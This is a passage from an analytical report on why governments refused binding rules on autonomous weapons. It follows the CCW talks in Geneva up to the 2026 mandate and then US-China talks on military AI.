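The US government used to think that the Geneva group could do without a working definition of autonomous weapons, because the law of armed conflict applies to every weapon. By 2024 it had partly changed its position. It wrote that the lack of consensus about the weapons' characteristics had led to "divergent perspectives about future outcomes", meaning that governments wanted different results partly because they had different weapons in mind.

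In a working paper on military AI submitted in June 2026, the Russian Federation (2026) said that terminology, including the definition of "AI" itself, needed further harmonisation. It said that even "starting discussions on restrictions and prohibitions" would be premature until states had agreed on a "basic language".

Like Iran's and Belarus's complaints about UN drafts, missing definitions are a reason to refuse a ban but not to refuse talks. And if the definition needs consensus, any government that dislikes the ban can block it by refusing to agree on a definition.

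Russia had also set demanding terms for a definition in 2024. Among other things, it had to suit engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists, allow for future weapons, leave no room for a reading that limits technological progress, and not rest on functions alone. The United States wanted a definition based on the function a machine performs and opposed technical criteria that might soon be outdated, so a text could hardly satisfy both governments in full.

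Treaty supporters reply that negotiations can begin with a working description and refine it. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), made for 39 parties to the convention, described the draft under discussion as a sufficient basis for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) likewise called it "a starting point". The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions is a precedent, since its negotiators settled which weapons counted during the talks. But the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all stayed out of that treaty, so the states with the most weapons may also object to a definition reached this way.

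By December 2025, government experts meeting in Geneva had provisionally agreed to characterise autonomous weapons largely by function, as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). They confirmed a characterisation by consensus in September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the American delegate said such an agreement had "long eluded us" (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). Russia's delegate said that his country's position on regulation "remains unchanged" and that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions.

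The missing definition was therefore at most one of several obstacles for Russia. Its June paper was about military AI in general, for which states still have no agreed terms, so the later statement does not strictly contradict it. But if Russia had been waiting only for a definition, it would presumably have changed its position at least slightly once it got one.

### China's definition as the substance of its position

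China's position is different because the scope of the ban it supports depends on how it defines the weapons. In 2018 it told the Geneva group that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A Chinese working paper that year listed five characteristics of such weapons: they are lethal, they act without human intervention or control throughout the task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn and expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

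In a second working paper, in 2022, China applied essentially the same list to what it called unacceptable autonomous weapons. It said acceptable ones could have a high degree of autonomy as long as they stayed under human control and people could suspend them at any time.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to fall under the ban, the ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want. A commander has little use for a weapon that cannot be called off and attacks regardless of target, and the law of armed conflict already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. Adding an off switch would exempt a weapon from the ban. Such a ban might still be useful as a first step, since later talks could widen it. China's condition for acceptable weapons is that people can always suspend them, which would be a real constraint if a treaty made it binding.

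Listing China simply as a supporter of a ban, based on its 2018 statement, is misleading. Klare and Liang place it among the states that were opposed or undecided in 2024, which fits its later conduct better. According to India's record of the March 2025 session, China, Israel and Singapore wanted to add "design" to the characterisation of the weapons. The addition would probably narrow the characterisation further by excluding systems that soldiers adapt for autonomous use. In September 2026, China asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus.

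This report does not count China among the governments that objected over definitions, because China proposed its own and said it would accept a ban based on them. Russia, by contrast, cited the lack of definitions as a reason to wait. Leaving China's proposal out of the count understates how much definitions matter to the chances of a treaty.

### The verification argument that governments did not make

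The difficulty of verification ought to be a strong argument against a treaty on autonomous weapons. The difference between a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that does not may be a few lines of software. An inspector could not see that difference by examining the aircraft, and the owner could change the software after the inspection. A state that complied would give up an advantage without knowing whether its rivals had done the same.

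Yet this argument does not appear in the Russian, American and Israeli texts discussed here, or in India's working paper and March statements. The American submission of 2024 mentions "verification and validation", but this means the Pentagon's tests of its own hardware and software.

A few passages come close to arguing that compliance could not be verified. India's remark that nobody knows how to quantify control implies that nobody could measure compliance either, but the delegate was discussing what the words meant. According to a Lieber Institute article, the United States regularly argues in Geneva that fixed standards would hold its forces back "against adversaries who face no such constraints". This argument may reflect doubts about whether an adversary would honour a treaty, but the article paraphrases it and does not mention inspection.

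Russia wanted to avoid outside scrutiny of itself, which is nearly the opposite of a verification reason, where a government fears that others will escape inspection. In its 2026 paper, Russia opposed "arbitrary international oversight" and wanted states to exchange information about military AI only voluntarily. In 2024 it had stressed that governments need not publish the results of their legal reviews of new weapons, and had called a mandatory international procedure for such reviews unnecessary.

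The New York consultations of May 2025 included a session on security, a natural place to discuss a treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists no statement by the United States, Russia, China, India or Israel at that session, although all five had spoken the day before.

Supporters of a treaty therefore had little to respond to, and they too have said little about inspection. In September 2026, France's delegate listed "verification measures" among the elements the Geneva experts had agreed on. The phrase may refer to testing or legal reviews, because the chair's summary at the same meeting lists no such item and the delegate's words reached the transcript through an interpreter and speech recognition software.

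One possible reply is that treaties on the conduct of war often have no inspectors. The convention's own protocol on blinding laser weapons has none, and states judge compliance mostly by what armies do. Another reply could draw on the American submission, in which the United States pointed out that autonomous weapons can automatically log what they do, which would help investigators after an attack. It was arguing that machines can improve accountability under present law, but the same logs could also be evidence of whether an army had kept to a treaty, if the army were willing to hand them over.

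Like the UN resolution on military AI, the Geneva drafts included no provision for inspections, which may be why governments did not cite the lack of verification as an objection. Governments that dislike outside scrutiny also have a motive not to raise it, since the obvious response would be to propose verification measures.

### Whether existing law is enough

Al-Monitor (2026) reported from the March session that Russia and the United States oppose new binding instruments, arguing that existing law is sufficient. Their written positions differ more than this report suggests.

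Israel made the most direct case for relying on existing law, writing in 2024 that it provides "a sufficient legal framework for any future use" of autonomous weapons in armed conflict. This claim covers weapons not yet invented, even though Israel noted in the same submission that understanding of the technology could change. Russia wrote that states could address their concerns through "faithful implementation" of existing rules.

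In its 2024 submission, the Biden administration held that the law of armed conflict "already provides the applicable framework" but wanted the Geneva group to clarify how that law applies and then see whether it had gaps. Because the administration left open whether there were gaps, the submission has no existing-law entry, though a looser reading would support one. In 2025 the Trump administration repeated the sentence about the framework almost word for word, but added that "new legal prohibitions or restrictions" would not solve the problems of military AI, which supports an existing-law entry.

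A substantive proposal supports both American replies. The draft articles that the United States and six allies had proposed would prohibit autonomous weapons designed to target civilians, to cause excessive civilian harm in every attack, or to operate outside their commanders' responsibility. United States (2025), a statement to the First Committee that October, welcomed Czechia as the latest endorser, after ten other states, so the Trump administration was still promoting its predecessor's text. But the draft articles mostly spell out what the law already forbids, and they would not require a human to decide on each attack.

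Supporters and opponents of a treaty agree more about current law than their conclusions suggest. Israel says that no rule requires human control, and the United States wrote in 2025 that limits on new weapons "cannot and should not be presumed" where the law is silent. Treaty supporters can accept both statements as descriptions of current law, but they see the lack of a rule as a problem, and Israel and the United States do not. In the ICRC's *Preserving human control over the use of force* (2025), Spoljaric reminded the New York consultations that she and Guterres had called for a new treaty in 2023. They were requesting a change in the law, so showing that autonomous weapons are lawful today does not answer them.

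Russia's best example of an adequate rule is Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Russia's 2026 paper praises the article's flexibility, because it does not specify how to conduct a review or require states to share the results. A supporter of a treaty could call the same features defects. The United States, Israel and India have not joined the protocol, although the Pentagon conducts legal reviews under its own policies. Austria's delegate warned in September 2026 of "a myriad of national approaches", which seems a likely result if each government designs its own reviews and keeps them to itself.

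### Military usefulness and innovation

In its 2024 submission, the United States argued against a treaty on humanitarian grounds, saying that new bans could impede "smart" weapons and leave armies using "dumb" ones that put more civilians at risk. It made the same case in 2025 under the heading "The Peril of Over-Regulation", and claimed that AI would save lives because efficient armies and humanitarians both want fewer wasted strikes. Russia had already praised autonomous weapons, and in its 2024 submission it added that they avoid problems caused by the operator's mental state and "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes".

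The American objection is a serious argument against banning every autonomous weapon. It is weaker against the two-tier treaty that many states in Geneva want, which would prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest. A precise missile defence system could remain legal under such a treaty. Several participants in New York wanted to go further and ban all weapons that target people or that operate without meaningful human control, according to Acheson (2025) in *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2*. The American objection applies more directly to that proposal.

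India was mainly concerned about research. In March 2025, several delegations wanted the rules to cover the development of weapons as well as their use. India's delegate answered that "hard to realize obligations" at the design stage would stigmatise technology, "stall innovation and hamper R&D". Although India supports a prohibition, it gets an innovation entry because it opposed a particular proposed limit. Its May working paper gets no entries because in it India stated the conditions under which it would accept rules.

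Russia's 2026 paper mentions innovation in one sentence, which calls restrictions that impede legitimate innovation "unacceptable". Russia also repeats its complaint about "responsible" military AI, adding that the idea lets a group of leading countries keep "complete freedom of action" while holding back technology in countries they consider undesirable. This complaint is the closest any of these texts comes to a competition reason, but it does not count as one because Russia did not say that limits would make it lose an advantage.

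In the same paper, Russia called "reliability, explainability and traceability" too subjective for a legal discussion. But it also listed reliability among the advantages of AI, and increased reliability as a way to keep weapons under human control.

### The right time and the right place

The United States had argued before the 2023 vote that legal groundwork must come before a treaty. In March of that year, Breaking Defense (2023) quoted a spokesman urging those who wanted a treaty to support an allied proposal "even if they only do so as an intermediate step". The United States gave essentially the same advice in 2024. In September 2026, it again listed how existing rules apply as one of the subjects on which the Geneva group needed more time, and said that the next mandate would almost certainly have to last several years.

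Careful legal groundwork can take that long, and the group had made progress. But the American texts never specified how much clarification would be enough or who would decide, so the condition could postpone negotiations indefinitely. Israel's request for a "careful and measured" approach has no end point either.

Treaty supporters draw the opposite conclusion from the speed of technical change. Acheson reports that Egypt asked at the New York consultations whether governments were trying to hit a moving target with an outdated mandate. Costa Rica argued that history shows it is far more effective to regulate weapons "before they are deployed by militaries at scale". Early rules may fit the technology badly, but waiting usually makes regulation harder because armies must then give up weapons they have already paid for and built tactics around.

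The forum argument appears in most of these texts. Russia and the Biden administration made it in their 2023 explanations of vote and repeated it in their 2024 submissions. In its 2026 paper on military AI, Russia also rejected a new UN working group, partly because the UN is short of money, and called the summits on responsible military AI "destructive". It wanted to leave the regulation of companies that supply military AI to "the discretion of the States", which counts as a sovereignty reason.

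According to Acheson, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States each objected to a parallel track in New York. Australia also spoke for 21 governments, which argued that a process outside Geneva would be a step backwards. Australia's *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists the 21. Four months later, nine of them, including France, Germany and Italy, were among the 39 parties in Brazil's joint statement. These nine preferred Geneva and wanted to negotiate there, so the 21-nation statement cannot be read as a refusal of binding rules, and this report does not count it. Counting it would add 11 forum entries, one for each of the other 12 governments except South Korea, which already has one.

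### Entries from the written positions and consultations

| Government and text | Entries |
|---|---|
| Russia, submission on autonomous weapons, 2024 | Definition, existing law, forum |
| United States, submission on autonomous weapons, 2024 | Definition, innovation, forum |
| Israel, submission on autonomous weapons, 2024 | Definition, existing law, forum |
| India, statements in Geneva, March 2025 | Definition, innovation |
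| United States, submission on military AI, 2025 | Definition, innovation, existing law, forum |
| Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States, New York consultations, May 2025 | Forum, once for each government |
| Russia, working paper on military AI, June 2026 | Definition, innovation, sovereignty, forum |

Of the 23 entries, nine are classified under forum, six under definition, four under innovation, three under existing law and one under sovereignty. Israel's entry under definition is the most debatable, because Israel's main point about "human control" was that the law does not require it, not that the term was unclear. The entry is classified there because Israel also disputed which weapons the talks should cover and said that prohibitions built on such concepts would be "problematic".

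Every government that set out its case at length disputed the terms, but governments did so in only half of the explanations of vote in the earlier table. This is probably partly because a delegation can say in one sentence that talks belong in Geneva, but needs several pages to explain why control is not the same as judgement.

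## What was blocked in the Geneva weapons talks

Governments that argued in writing against an autonomous weapons treaty could also block one in Geneva without a vote, because the CCW decides by consensus. Between 2023 and 2026 they rejected specific wording, and treaty supporters dropped much of it to keep the talks going.

### The mandate of 2023

In November 2023, the parties gave the Group of Governmental Experts its last mandate, which was to "further consider and formulate" the elements of an instrument, by consensus and "without prejudging its nature", as well as "other possible measures". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, reading this mandate aloud when the final session opened in August 2026.

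This wording postponed the main disagreement. Governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed any treaty could both agree to the work and hope to win the argument later. The chair kept to this compromise in 2026, when he told delegates that their task was "nothing less, but also nothing more".

The official report of the 2025 annual meeting (United Nations, 2025) repeats the deadline for the experts, who were to meet for ten days a year and finish as soon as possible, preferably before the end of 2025. They needed until September 2026 to finish.

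Outsiders cannot read the objections that shaped the published mandate. Russia objected to observers taking part in the 2023 annual meeting, so the parties met informally throughout and negotiated the outcome behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. The organisation called the mandate weak.

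### The rolling text and its last revisions

The chair recorded the group's progress in the rolling text, which he revised after each session. The text's working characterisation was a system that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. This is closer to the American definition than to China's, because a weapon can qualify even if it cannot learn and people can stop it. Accepting the characterisation did not commit governments to a ban, because it only settled which weapons the other provisions applied to.

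By September 2025 many governments thought the text was good enough to negotiate from, as Brazil said on behalf of 39 parties. A group including Norway, Pakistan, Spain and Switzerland thanked the chair for the latest revision in a joint working paper for that year's annual meeting, published by the United Nations (2025), and said delegations had strengthened its core elements. Pakistan has one of the world's larger armies, so the split did not simply follow military strength. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, more cautiously found some common ground among states but thought results would require more political will and leadership.

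Governments could call the text ready for negotiation while its wording was still in dispute. Under Box IV, a set of provisions on preventing harm throughout a weapon's life, states would take measures "in addition to their legal obligations". In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch wanted this phrase deleted, partly because one of the measures, the legal review of new weapons, is already an obligation for many states. It also argued that the phrase gave the whole box less weight than the rest of the text, which would matter if the text became a treaty.

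The chair circulated a new version without the boxes in June 2026 and put it into the group's draft final report in July. In August he added his own suggestions and held three more rounds of informal consultations. When the last session opened on 31 August, he warned delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours.

Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that a majority at the session supported the draft, but that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat told her that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Two diplomats said Washington had also formally asked at least six countries to support its position on the draft, and one of the diplomats took this as a sign that the Americans were trying to reach consensus. That is plausible,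 because a government content to see the talks fail would have needed allies less.

The group adopted a report, which Løvold calls heavily watered down. American and Russian negotiators had first got several safeguards on ethics and oversight removed, according to *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet NV. NV was relaying a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the negotiations. Neither government explained the late changes to Reuters. The Russian mission did not comment, and the American mission did not immediately respond.

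The adopted report probably understates the disagreement, because it omits provisions that two governments would not accept. Delegates had confirmed by consensus how to characterise the weapons, but they still disagreed about whether an instrument should be binding, how much human involvement it should require, and whether the law of armed conflict needed new rules or only clarification.

### Russia's dispute over observers

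Well before the Review Conference opened, the parties seemed to be struggling to find a government willing to preside, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025). The organisation found this unsurprising because some states had used procedural arguments to prevent debate at earlier meetings. Julian Thöni, a Swiss ambassador, eventually took the chair.

Russia had been trying to restrict observers for years. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reported that Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for the 2024 annual meeting only if the parties limited what observers could do. Russia accepted the rules for the experts' last session in August 2026, but said its consent would be "null and void" if observers politicised the work or accused a state party of anything. It insisted that this arrangement set no precedent.

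Two smaller CCW meetings, on mines, booby traps and explosive remnants of war, ended without an agenda on 12 and 13 November 2026, the days before the conference. The reason Russia gave at the meeting on the second day was that the European Union, an observer since 1995, had "continued to abuse its status" in order to "politicise the discussion" (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and in a non-political manner, and it wanted any state party to be able to stop them.

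Ireland, speaking for the EU, called the Russian conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany objected that they would give one delegation powers that belong to the president, and the United Kingdom complained that giving observers a slot at the end of the day implied that they "have nothing to add". The United States also opposed the conditions, so the two main opponents of a treaty were not working together, at least on procedure.

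Russia then blocked the agenda of the Review Conference itself on Monday 16 November, Arete News reported. Løvold infers, reasonably, that the dispute is linked to the EU's habit of using its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Russia's complaint about the EU was probably sincere rather than a way to use up time and avoid a decision on autonomous weapons, because Russia had made similar demands since 2023 and had just obstructed two meetings where no AI proposal was at stake.

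The count excludes Russia's objection because it was about who may speak, not about limits on AI. A looser reading could count it as a forum reason, since that category includes objections to procedure. Whatever Russia intended, the dispute left less public evidence of governments' reasons. Reuters reports that some formal meetings had to be cancelled. Delegates settled the wording of the mandate in closed meetings, where no government had to give its reasons publicly.

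### The positions during the week

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the parties launch negotiations to produce a legally binding protocol by 2028. According to Løvold, a clear majority backed the proposal early in the week, and a dozen states supported a shorter deadline of one year.

By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) gives a similar figure of around 100. The campaign also says 130 countries support such an instrument and more than 70 have said they are ready to negotiate. These figures measure different things, and a government can support a treaty in principle without being ready to negotiate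 one.

Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that a US working paper dated 4 November proposed five more years of work by the expert group, leading to a non-binding instrument. The United States maintained that the law of armed conflict already applies and that a new treaty is unnecessary. It said nobody had shown that these weapons are inherently indiscriminate or needlessly cruel, or that they call for new bans. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians, so it would be contrary to the convention's humanitarian purpose to "hamper responsible innovation". The working paper therefore has two entries, one for existing law and one for innovation.

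Two other arguments in the paper fit none of the seven categories. The first was that governments can adopt non-binding rules faster and update them as technology changes. This is often true, but the United States asked for five years to produce such rules, while its opponents wanted to finish a binding protocol in two. The second was that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratify it. The same objection applies to almost any treaty, and the CCW already works this way because its parties choose which protocols to join.

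Russia had already said in September that it still opposed new restrictions. Reuters lists Israel with Russia and the United States among the arms producers that opposed binding rules, but does not report Israel's reason.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The most detailed account of the final two days comes from Løvold. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and he was describing closed meetings, so his account needs some caution. Reuters confirms the outline, citing diplomats who said negotiators had argued for hours overnight over a handful of words. Løvold says the proposed mandate changed as follows.

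| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumably a protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
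| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark text that delegations have not agreed on. Delegates were also arguing over what the instrument would do. One heavily qualified sentence suggested that it would mostly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". This resembles the American position that existing law is adequate but needs explaining.

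The "framework protocol" on Friday afternoon puzzled delegates, according to Løvold, because the CCW is already a framework convention with five protocols on particular weapons. By 2:00, before the final dispute over "negotiate", supporters had agreed to replace "protocol" with "instrument". This was the largest concession of the night, because a protocol is a treaty, while the new text promised only to negotiate an instrument that might not be binding.

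Russia still refused. It reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", although the convention's full title refers to "Prohibitions or Restrictions" on the use of certain weapons. Russia could have argued that accepting the title as a description of existing protocols did not oblige it to promise new ones in advance, but it did not say so publicly. The only reason circulating was the hallway remark about missing instructions from Moscow, which the count excludes.

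The parties to the talks agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 but did not settle whether it would be binding. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), countries have two years to suggest rules, which could be legally binding or optional.

The verb alone may matter less than the overnight dispute suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee's work led to a treaty in 2024. But there, governments had agreed from the start that the result would be a convention. In Geneva both the verb and the noun became weaker, and the final text no longer mentioned prohibitions.

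The new mandate is a small step forward from the 2023 one because the parties are now to produce an instrument, not only its elements. Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding protocol within the CCW, which partly supports Løvold's conclusion that they got what they had sought. But the United States had asked for five years and a guaranteed non-binding result, and it got two years and a mandate that leaves open whether the result will be binding. Russia had opposed any legally binding instrument since at least 2023, yet it accepted a process that could still lead to one.

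According to ABC News, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it pessimistically. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

### Stated and inferred reasons

The table separates what governments said publicly from what others reported or inferred.

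| Government and refusal | Reason it gave in public | Reported or inferred by others | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia, safeguards in the experts' report, September 2026 | None for the deletions | The United States considers existing law sufficient | No stated reason |
| Russia, agendas of CCW meetings, November 2026 | The EU politicises the discussion | Anger at EU statements on Ukraine | Not counted |
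| United States, binding treaty, November 2026 | Existing law applies; a treaty could hamper innovation | It wants a freer hand to develop weapons | Existing law, innovation |
| Russia, "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", November 2026 | None | No instructions from Moscow; it wants a freer hand | No stated reason |
| Israel, binding rules, November 2026 | None reported | It produces such weapons | No stated reason |

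The "freer hand" explanation comes from the Associated Press, in a report that ABC News carried. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) makes the related point that the reluctant states are those that have the technology. Both are plausible accounts of motive and come close to a competition reason, but no government said in these talks that it refused binding rules in order to keep a military advantage.

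India and Türkiye also have no entry. Le Poidevin reports that both supported the American preference for something closer to guidelines than a treaty, but she quotes neither government.

Reporters have sometimes supplied a verification argument too. In March 2023, Breaking Defense wrote that Washington feared a treaty would hold back useful technology in "those countries that actually comply", which suggests that others would cheat. The State Department spokesman quoted in the article said only that it was not the right time for negotiations, and pointed to basic disagreements among states in the expert group. The doubt about compliance appears in the journalist's summary but not in the spokesman's remarks.

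In a critical account from March 2026, Events in Focus (2026) wrote that Russia, Israel, India, Australia, South Korea and the United States had consistently blocked negotiations on a treaty. The word "blocked" does not show what each government refused or why. By that month, India had supported a narrow prohibition and Australia had argued publicly for keeping the work in Geneva, though these governments may have been less helpful in private.

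### How one refusal can decide the result

The General Assembly decides by majority, and in late 2025 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to six. A year later in Geneva, three of the six states that had voted against it opposed a mandate that about 100 countries supported. Their objections had not become more common or more persuasive, but the Geneva talks required consensus, so the supporters had to give way.

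Deciding by consensus also favours the government that least minds the talks failing. The expert group's mandate was about to expire, and without a new one its work would have stopped. Supporters of a treaty had the most to lose from that, which probably explains why they kept offering weaker wording through the night. The final text was roughly what the most reluctant government would accept. Other governments' objections changed it little, except on points that government was willing to concede.

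The reasons governments give most often therefore do not necessarily decide the outcome. In their explanations of vote and written positions, governments most often cite the forum or definitions, but neither reason explains the November result very well. The proposal was to negotiate in the forum that Russia, the United States and Israel had all preferred. The experts had agreed on a characterisation of the weapons two months earlier, though other terms, such as "human control", were still in dispute. Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate", which adds nothing to the count, shaped the mandate more than any other recorded objection.

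The consensus rule also makes opposition hard to measure. Once Russia had refused a word, any other government that disliked it could stay silent and avoid blame. Løvold mentions only Russian objections in the last hours, but the United States might still have rejected "negotiate" if Russia had given in.

Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has turned from "an aspiration to a requirement" and gives any single state disproportionate leverage. There is a reasonable case for requiring consensus, because rules on autonomous weapons will have limited effect if the countries that build most of them take no part. But a government can agree to a text without joining it, so Russia could have let the others negotiate a protocol and then stayed out. By refusing, it prevented them from starting to negotiate binding rules for themselves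 within the convention.

The convention allows negotiations to begin without consensus. Stop Killer Robots explains that under Article 8, a state can send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol. If a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, the UN convenes a negotiating conference open to all states. The 98 states in the campaign's count would be enough even if some of them were not parties. The conference would still have to choose how to make decisions, and if it kept to consensus, Russia could attend and object again.

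Some supporters would rather negotiate outside the CCW. Shortly before the conference, Grete Herlofson of the Norwegian Red Cross urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process modelled on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. Governments could then adopt a text without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

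## Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese presidents met six times between November 2023 and November 2026 but signed no binding agreement on AI. The American side publicly rejected limits in posts, speeches and interviews around the time of the talks, but not in its official accounts of them.

### How the two governments report private talks

After a meeting, each government normally publishes its own summary, called a readout, of what its leader said and what the two sides agreed. The other side does not have to approve it. A joint statement is a single text that both governments have accepted. Readouts and joint statements are usually not binding. The 1969 Vienna Convention on treaties deals with written agreements but does not rule out that spoken ones can also be binding.

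Governments rarely explain in their readouts why they did not agree on something. A government whose proposal failed may want to try again, which is harder once the refusal is public. The government that refused gains little by announcing it, and officials speak more freely if they don't expect to be quoted.

| Meeting | Result on AI | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, California, November 2023 | Agreement to hold government talks | Separate readouts |
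| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of views between officials | Separate readouts |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Similar wording in separate readouts |
| Busan, South Korea, October 2025 | No agreement announced | Separate accounts |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Guardrails discussed, nothing signed | Separate accounts |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | Separate lists of results |
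| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, according to the United States | Spoken remarks |

### Woodside and Geneva

*Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) noted that expectations were modest when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Woodside on 15 November 2023. A few days earlier, the South China Morning Post had cited unnamed sources as saying that the two presidents would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads. They announced no such pledge, and neither government's readout mentioned one. One side may have refused it, or the newspaper's sources may have been wrong. The White House said the presidents had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks, and China listed a dialogue on AI among the results.

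Export controls came up in both readouts as a separate dispute. Biden said the United States would keep preventing the use of its advanced technology against its own security. Xi said American controls seriously harmed China's legitimate interests.

The promised talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 between officials from the White House and State Department and a Chinese delegation led by the foreign ministry. American officials told reporters anonymously beforehand that they did not expect concrete results and that their policies for protecting technology were not up for negotiation. This ruled out bargaining over export controls, but this report does not count it as a refusal to accept limits on AI.

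Both governments afterwards called the discussion constructive. The United States said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China said it had firmly objected to American restrictions on its AI sector, and that it wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing the technology. The two sides issued no joint text and held no second round before Biden left office.

In a speech at the National Defense University that October, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, supported further dialogue with China to understand the risks and avoid misperceptions. He said this dialogue did not reduce American concern about China's use of AI for repression and against US security, but he did not give that concern as a reason to decline an agreement.

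### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi came closest to an agreed limit in Lima on 16 November 2024. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. An official Chinese summary included the same point about nuclear weapons, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

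The commitment covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon, but not the warning systems or recommended targets that a president would rely on when deciding. It is not legally binding and includes no means of checking compliance.

The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes Sullivan as calling human control over nuclear weapons a "straightforward proposition" and "a good place to start". He said the agreement did not come from a fear that either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons over to AI. The two countries could probably agree partly because neither had to stop doing anything. Sullivan did not say what the next step would be or what stood in its way.

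The statement is also relevant to China's refusal, two months earlier, to support the Seoul blueprint on military AI. Outside analysts attributed that refusal to the blueprint's nuclear clause. The clause covered all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, while the Lima wording covered only the decision to use them. China may have objected to the wider scope. It may also have preferred to settle the question directly with Washington rather than endorse a text from an American ally's summit.

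### Contacts in 2025

Trade dominated talks between the two countries in the first year of Donald Trump's second term. After meeting in Geneva in May 2025, the two governments issued a joint statement on trade, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) describes as the first in many years. They could evidently agree on a common text when both wanted one.

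Trump and Xi met in Busan in October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths, American semiconductor manufacturers and access to China's market. In its own readout, China named AI among the fields with good prospects for cooperation, along with others such as telecom fraud and infectious diseases, but it announced no agreement on AI.

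Academics and former officials continued to hold separate talks. At a January event that Brookings (2025) held with Tsinghua University, one speaker wanted the wider public to know how dangerous AI is as a military tool. Such meetings can help governments prepare for official talks, but participants cannot make commitments on a government's behalf.

In May 2025, Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, which could leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

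Vance's remark is close to a competition reason, and partly a verification reason, because it depends on doubt about what China would do. It has no entry here because he was unsure and did not reject a proposal, and because he was talking about the United States pausing while China continued. A binding agreement with China would be meant to prevent that. His remark is therefore a good argument against pausing alone but a weak one against a joint limit, unless one also assumes that China would cheat.

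### The dialogue and the incident channel

According to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 without signing anything. The White House presented the visit mainly as a gain for workers, farmers and industry in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026).

By September the two governments were talking about AI again at a lower level. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a first AI dialogue between them, which must mean the first under Trump, since they had already met about AI in Geneva in 2024.

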